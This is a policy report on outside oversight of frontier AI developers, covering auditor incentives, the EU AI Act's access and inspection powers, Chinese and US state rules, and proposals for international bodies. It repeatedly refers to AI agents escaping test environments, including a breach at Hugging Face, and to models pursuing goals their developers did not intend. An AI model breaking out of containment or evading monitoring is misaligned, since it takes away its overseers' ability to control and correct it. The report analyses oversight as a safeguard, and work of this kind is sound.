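The mildest change is a common fund that developers or governments pay into and that pays the auditors. Anthropic supports the idea in principle. When it announced that it would pay for Faculty's work, it said long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reports. A fund helps only if developers can't leave it when they dislike a report. If they still choose their auditor, lenient auditors will still get more work.

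A regulator could assign the auditor instead, which would remove almost all of that advantage. This is closest to what Gujarat did, and it seems the best of the five options where audits are compulsory. A developer could reasonably object to a particular auditor, such as one that also works closely with a rival, so it would need some right of refusal. But if it could refuse without giving reasons, it would soon be choosing its auditor again. The regulator would also need to know enough about the work to match auditors to it.

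Accreditation sets a minimum level of competence for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, since an expert in biological risk may know little about chip accounting. But accreditors need a standard to apply. In *The Launch of AVERI*, AVERI co-founder Miles Brundage calls the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and says that a more detailed one has yet to be written.

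Accreditation is more effective if someone checks the auditors' work afterwards. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The PCAOB raises both *p* and *R*, much as the rechecks did in Gujarat. Brundage wants a similar body for AI. It would be outside the civil service so that it could pay enough to attract experts, but the government would approve its standards.

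The American reform still let companies hire their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. An AI version of the reform would also have to recheck findings about models that may have changed since the audit. Larkfield would need to keep the exact version the first team tested and give a second outside team access to it. The public would have more reason to trust the findings, but Larkfield would have to share its secrets with more people.

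Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer that will pay for the damage wants to know how likely it is, so an auditor gains nothing by overstating Larkfield's safety. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began this way, when a boiler explosion in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. Credit ratings offer some evidence that findings depend on who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

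But insurers care only about losses they have to cover. If Larkfield's policy pays at most $500 million, its insurer loses no more from a $50 billion accident than from a $500 million one. Some insurers also want to exclude AI risks altogether, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide whether they may. Two of the paper's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI and would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

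Commercial auditors are building on accounting practice. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, welcomes a joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC. It combines an established security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Regular retesting is sensible, but the auditor still has an incentive to be lenient unless someone other than the developer buys the product.

### The evaluators available

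CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, alongside larger firms such as Accenture. METR is the most prominent and has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026, it announced funding commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions it received in 2024. In October 2024, RAND announced that it and METR would share about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders (RAND 2024).

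METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. On its funding page, it also says it can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. Barnes had earlier described a looser policy in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, under which METR would accept such gifts within limits, but not from senior decision-makers. She acknowledged there that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

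Evaluators that refuse developers' money depend on philanthropy. Infobae reports that METR's funders include organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risk, and that its critics include David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration. METR therefore faces suspicion both that it will be too lenient because its staff have former colleagues at the developers, and that it will be too alarmist because its donors are worried about AI. Publishing its methods should help address both concerns.

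Other groups have different rules about which funding they accept. AVERI accepts gifts from non-executive employees of frontier developers, says that no donor provides most of its money, and reports offers of free model use from five companies. One of its funders, Coefficient Giving, has also given more than $22 million in general support to the research group Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. If a few large donors support much of the field, their priorities may influence what it studies. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models perform industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

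Money may no longer be the main constraint. Barnes wrote in her post that fundraising limited METR's hiring, partly because AI companies were offering such high pay. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports her saying more recently that METR was struggling to find enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Few evaluators could come close to that, but even a small team can find real faults, as METR and Redwood Research did when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring.

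Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability laboratory at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom expects that, without government oversight, evaluators will start "rubber-stamping". He is arguing for his own proposal, since Fathom promotes a system of government-licensed evaluators and helped draft a bill to create one. But his reasoning matches what happened in Gujarat.

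The research literature is also immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing AI within larger systems and found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. Most had no external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents didn't specify the auditor's role.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations are worth little unless a law requires developers to act on the results, and that they divert effort from passing such laws. The first claim fits the Gujarat evidence well, but the second is weaker. California's suit against OpenAI cites incidents that outside researchers found, and legislators may find it easier to regulate a danger that someone has already documented.

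## Laws that require audits or inspections

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law can give an overseer a right of access that the developer can't withdraw, and can penalise refusal. By December 2026, few laws did this for advanced AI, and the European Union's went furthest. China was checking products before public release, and US states were moving ahead of the federal government.

### The EU's powers over models

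The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

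The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under the Act. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets the office demand documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 93* then lets it tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

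The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates the model, up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which the company could otherwise use to learn the questions and train its next model to pass. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed employee-like access for outside evaluators as a voluntary step, whereas the Commission can demand it in a decision with a deadline.

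The Commission chooses the experts. This resembles the system that produced more honest reports on Gujarat's factories, where someone other than the plant picked the auditor. A developer can object to an expert but must give reasons. The Commission considers whether experts share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Considering contracts may count against some of the people who know the models best, since Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI.

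Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has a turnover of €10 billion, its fine could reach €300 million, which is hundreds of times the price of a moderate audit. The Commission must first send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

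In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner by ordering interim measures if it sees a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach. These measures may include keeping a model off the market, which Larkfield might fear more than the fine.

### When officials can enter a building

Officials' right to enter a developer's offices comes from a separate part of the Act, which covers AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) rather than the models inside them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended that part in July. According to *Article 75* in the Commission's edition, the AI Office now has sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* gives the text on inspections.

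| | General-purpose models | Systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The developer must answer | The company must answer a formal decision, but may decline a "simple request" |
| Technical access | Weights, code and hosting, up to employee level | Access to the system and explanations of it |
| Entry | None | Business premises in the EU; officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
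| Who checks | The AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Office, outside experts or national authorities |
| Penalty | Fines | Fines and periodic penalty payments |

The right of entry applies only inside the EU. Officials could visit Larkfield's sales office in Dublin, but if the company's training records and senior researchers are in California, officials would have to work remotely or rely on what the company sent them. When officials inspect American developers, the power to demand access to the model is therefore probably more useful than the power to search an office.

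EU member states have given the EU's AI Office the power to inspect AI companies on their territory. While the governments were still negotiating, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspectors' powers to those in competition law, which the Commission has long used to search companies it suspects of price-fixing. If a company obstructs an AI inspection, national authorities must help and can call in the police. In countries that require a judge's permission for a search, the judge can refuse one that is arbitrary or excessive, but can't demand the AI Office's case file or rule that the inspection is unnecessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office acted lawfully.

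Agreeing was easier for EU governments than it would be for most others, because they already had a common market, a common court and decades of experience with Commission inspectors, and because the leading developers are mostly American. They also kept some powers at the national level. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the AI Office must work with a national authority if its investigation involves a public body's data or AI system.

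### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act.

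The Act requires developers to test their most powerful models. Developers that sign the Code also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it has made a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator, for example by advertising for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

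The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers poor terms may get no qualified applicants. Larkfield could advertise for a team to start in three weeks, with no access to the model's reasoning and a strict limit on publication, and then truthfully report that it found no one. The AI Office would have to judge whether Larkfield had made a real effort to find evaluators.

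Signatories to the Code agree not only to a check before launch but also to give some outside researchers free access to their models after release, including to versions with few safeguards.

Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories of the Code. Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in July 2025 that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back Europe's AI industry. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said the rest of the Code was harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

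These objections aren't a general refusal of outside evaluators. xAI accepted the chapter that requires them and rejected the one on copyright. Meta's objection was broader and may have included the evaluation rules, but Kaplan's statement didn't mention them specifically.

### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission prefers discussions with AI developers to fines. Its AI Act Service Desk describes regular technical discussions as "a first tool of choice" and says the Commission may use its formal powers where those discussions aren't enough.

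The AI Office soon used the mildest of its powers, sending its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers in the EU. A developer that ignores a request about its model can face a fine, even though each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The rule that companies may decline a simple request appears only in the part of the Act on AI systems.

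Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined the informal discussions. Many news reports repeated the figure of 30 companies, but it refers to the second set, so it is a poor guide to how many developers had to explain their safety testing.

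The summer's incidents sharpened the Commission's tone. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Citing Euronews, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

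By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, who expected them to begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. It had apparently not yet used its deeper powers, which include employee-level access and entry to offices. It may not have been ready to use all of them, since etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself.

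### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

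That answer can be challenged, because a model that breaks out of a test hasn't gone on sale. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, which would treat the breach as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But the companies could reply that Article 55 covers only models that are, or soon will be, on the market. The outcome may depend on how closely the escaped agents were related to products already on sale in Europe.

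If the narrow reading is right, the Commission can demand deep access to released models but may have no authority over models that a company uses only internally.

The American government could also obstruct the Commission's access to models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. If it issued a similar order for a model the Commission was demanding to access, the developer couldn't obey both.

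### China's checks before release

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require a security assessment and registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. They do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public.

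Developers apply through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which passes the application to the national office. They submit:

- a security assessment, which they may carry out themselves or commission from someone else;
- the rules their staff used to label training data;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- a set of test questions.

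A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Many of the risks concern what the model says, including political content the government bans, so a model could pass even if it were capable of attacking another company's computers.

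The regulator can also inspect a service after its launch. The developer must then explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works, and give the regulator technical help. If a developer refuses to correct a violation, the regulator can suspend the service.

The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, so Chinese developers evidently treat these checks as routine, though a company that refuses them can't lawfully launch its product. The regulator's power is strongest at launch. The measures wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory before its developer offered it to the public, although China's cybersecurity laws might. Beijing recently sent officials into laboratories, which suggests that it wants to examine models earlier.

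### American state laws

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill that would have required audits for developers of AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was complying with the law and with its own safety plan. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the state's attorney general the full version on request.

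OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and said the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although he said smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

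The next two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require external audits. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Failing to report or making false statements carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

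Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law also sets rules on auditors' access, keeping records and publishing results. Developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before releasing a new or modified frontier model.

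How useful these audits are will depend largely on whether auditors can criticise a company's framework or only check that the company follows it. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires it to review its agents' logs once a month. An auditor who finds 12 reviews in a year could report full compliance, even if an agent can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon.

California has started to regulate auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early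 2027.

The two approaches could complement each other, because Illinois will soon need qualified auditors and a standard for them to apply, and California is trying to produce both. But an Illinois audit doesn't have to follow a California standard, and if the states adopt different standards, developers will have good reason to complain about duplicated work.

### The federal government

Federal measures have mostly been voluntary. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* cites Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who contrasts the voluntary federal process under Executive Order 14409 with the binding duties in California and the EU. The White House accord commits its signatories to external audits but sets no penalties.

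On 9 October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. No federal statute required such reports, so it is unclear what a developer would risk by failing to report an incident, though few companies would want to defy the White House openly. The FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules, was still a proposal.

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them or courts could strike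 them down. If Congress replaces state laws with a weaker national rule, the Illinois audits could disappear before the first one takes place.

### Why developers support some of these laws

A developer may support a law for commercial reasons as well as because it thinks AI is dangerous. A single national rule is cheaper to follow than dozens of state ones. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company that had done both would have had no extra work. Even a developer that disliked audits could benefit from a federal audit law that overrode state laws.

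A law also puts the same burden on a developer's rivals. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The argument is sound, though it is also self-interested, since Anthropic already published much of what the law would require.

Companies that support a law early may also get more say in its standards. If Congress required the audits in the White House accord, it might well start from the practices the signatories had already chosen. In Europe, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers had better access than other groups to the experts drafting the Code.

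Critics say that developers use this influence to get weak rules and then take credit for supporting them. There is some evidence for this in the history of the American bills. California's legislators, at Anthropic's suggestion, removed a provision from SB 1047 that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster happened. The RAISE Act originally had maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts, and the technology industry lobbied against it. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support after Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a weaker version. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly.

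The companies' support may still have been sincere, and stronger laws may not have been available. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support when the bill still required annual audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the one bill that kept its audit requirement, even though its supporters had already weakened it in the hope that he would sign it. A legislator who expects a veto may reasonably prefer a law on incident reports to no law.

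A company shows more clearly that it accepts oversight when it supports provisions that would limit its own control, such as an auditor it doesn't choose, access it can't narrow and a penalty large enough to deter violations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain none of these, so developers gave up little by praising them. The EU's rules contain all three, but most developers' signatures on the Code are weak evidence that they welcome these provisions, because the Act would have bound them whether or not they signed.

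## Proposals for international oversight bodies

The EU can demand access to a model because its member states created a common authority and gave it that power. No worldwide body has a similar power over AI. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have proposed many worldwide bodies. They range from a panel of scientists who write reports, which would require states to give up almost no power, to an inspectorate that could stop a training run, which would require them to give up a great deal.

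*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) grouped the tasks that might need doing internationally into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on the technology's risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. Only the governance organisation would have an oversight role, but the other three might give states reasons to cooperate with it.

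### Assessing the science

The UN now has something close to the proposed commission. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members. They serve in a personal capacity for three years and summarise the evidence in an annual report, without telling governments what to do. Military AI is outside their remit. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy. According to Biometric Update, the next Dialogue is due in May 2027, and the General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on 15 December 2026 to build support for it.

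A state gives up very little to a panel like this. It can't veto the panel's findings, but it doesn't have to hand over any records. The panel called the Hugging Face breach "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI, but it couldn't require OpenAI to provide its logs. Its assessment of the next incident will therefore depend on what companies and their evaluators choose to release.

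Ho and colleagues expected such a commission to struggle with immature science and political pressure. An annual report is also slow for a field where developers release new models every few months. Still, governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on inspections to prevent it, so a shared account of the evidence could help later negotiations even if the panel never gets stronger powers.

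### Sharing access to AI

The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced systems and make them available to countries without them. Ho and colleagues warned that some of those systems could help people do harm, and that many countries lack the infrastructure to benefit from them. Some states might still accept safety rules in exchange for access.

Access is one of the main concerns of China's own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish it as an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian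 countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states. Xinhua adds that WAICO aims to promote global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no power to enter a laboratory, demand records or penalise a member, so joining seems to commit a state to little beyond cooperation and consultation. However, WAICO has a founding treaty and a headquarters, so its members could add powers later without first building an organisation.

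### Setting standards

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later, when Britain became coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

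Members of the network share testing methods and have tested models together to see whether they get the same results. This is useful because a developer is more likely to accept one well-understood test than ten slightly different ones. But the network has no inspectors, and membership doesn't give one country the right to test another's models. Britain and the United States were founding members, yet in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers.

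The Advanced AI Governance Organisation would go further by setting standards. These might specify, for example, how developers should test whether models could help people make biological weapons. The organisation might then train regulators in countries with few experts. States that wrote its standards into law could no longer attract developers with looser rules. Ho and colleagues expected that it would be hard to revise the standards fast enough and to get the important states to join.

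The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding on countries that ratify it but leaves them considerable discretion. Each country supervises compliance through its own domestic mechanism and can exclude activities that protect its national security.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to agree common standards through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

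- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with bad actors unable to get hold of it.

The third guardrail is ambiguous. If each government chooses its own experts, a state would give up nothing to foreigners. The compact would change a great deal if experts from one G20 country could examine developers in another, but the British text doesn't say they could. It does offer other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which might appeal to governments without their own testers.

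The institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham hopes to reach agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report that relays Politico's account. Britain will probably avoid any big step in Miami and start private talks. One unnamed source described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that some in London doubt the whole G20 will agree.

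The G20 is small and includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the leading developers. But it works by consensus and has no treaty or inspection body. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's plan with President Trump's dismissal of guardrails. An agreement that every member could sign might well leave each government to decide whether its own companies comply.

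### Keeping a register of incidents

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter proposing an international oversight body. It would set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The scientists said the registry should eventually be public. They also wanted developers to begin by keeping frontier models under independent oversight and air-gapped, meaning physically disconnected from outside networks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

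A register of incidents could reveal patterns that no single company would notice. If agents at Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, escaped through a flaw in a widely used testing tool and Larkfield reported it, the oversight body could warn every other developer that uses the tool. The register would first need rules on what counts as an incident, how soon developers must report it, and who may read the details before the flaw is fixed.

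A state would have to make its companies report incidents and allow the information to leave the country. Many governments would hesitate, because a rival might learn from a detailed report how to attack the same system. Candid countries would also look worse than secretive ones, as candid companies already do. If two countries each had 80 incidents, and one registered all of them while the other registered only 20, the first would appear four times as dangerous. The registrar would need some way to check for missing reports, which would make it partly an inspector.

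Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. He may be right about the cause, but containment standards are supposed to prevent such failures. A stronger objection is that agents sometimes need a network to do useful work, so a strict air gap would make some tests less realistic. The scientists asked for the air gap only as a starting point.

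OpenAI proposed international standards on 21 September, shortly before Sam Altman addressed the UN. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) describes the proposal as a plan for tracking the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

### Certifying national regulators

An international body could check governments and leave them to check companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions in this way:

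1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the job of enforcing them.
3. The organisation examines the law and how well the regulator applies it. It doesn't license companies or individual AI projects.
4. If the state meets the standards, the organisation certifies it. A state that later stops enforcing them can lose its certificate.
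5. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that impose both trade restrictions, so that a state can't benefit from the protected market without helping to enforce the restrictions. They borrowed parts of the design from the international organisations for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering.

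Suppose Larkfield's home country exports $200 billion of goods a year that depend on local AI, and that meeting the standards would cost its economy $30 billion a year. If it stays out, it loses its sales of these goods to certified countries, so joining is cheaper only if those countries buy more than 15% of the exports. Each country that joins enlarges the certified market, which puts more pressure on those still outside. In practice the losses would be smaller, because exporters could find other buyers.

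The import ban would also hurt the countries that impose it, because they would lose imports their businesses may rely on. It would work poorly against the United States or China, which have large home markets and supply much of the AI that other countries use. Customs officers would have trouble telling which goods involve AI from an uncertified country, since a car's designers might have used such AI without leaving any trace of it in the car. The ban might also face a challenge under world trade rules.

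Certification requires less of states than inspection does. Foreign reviewers would read laws and question officials, while the state's own regulator handled companies' confidential information. The state would still have to let outsiders judge its enforcement, and it could no longer choose to have no rules. The United States has no federal law on incident reporting, so it might have trouble qualifying at present. Because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a certified country could run a military project without outside review.

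### Inspecting laboratories and data centres

Proposals for an AI inspectorate usually refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need a similar body for the most powerful AI. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how developers deployed them, and require audits.

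Under such a system, states would probably first declare their large data centres and training runs. Inspectors would compare these declarations with chip records and electricity use, visit some of the sites and examine the models. They would report discrepancies to a board of member states, which would decide how to respond. A state would have to admit foreign officials to some of its most valuable facilities and accept that it couldn't keep everything there secret. If the board asked, it would also have to restrain a company that its own regulator was satisfied with.

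The OpenAI leaders proposed an authority with more power, in one respect, than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has. IAEA inspectors check that states haven't diverted nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license power stations and decide whether they are safe to run. An AI authority that could restrict deployment would be both an inspector and a safety regulator.

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the research institute Chatham House rejected the comparison between nuclear and AI governance in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Nuclear inspectors deal with specific materials whose physical properties scientists understand and can measure, whereas AI has no equivalent. This is a serious difficulty because someone can copy a model without removing anything that inspectors would notice was missing. Supporters can answer that inspectors could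 count chips instead. That would help inspectors find a large project, but not judge whether the resulting model was dangerous.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, did not recommend creating an international AI agency. It said that an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated.

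Finland and Norway revived the idea of an international oversight body for AI on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members only to "explore creating an international institution", though news reports often described the initiative as a demand for an AI version of the IAEA. The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call also asks companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents.

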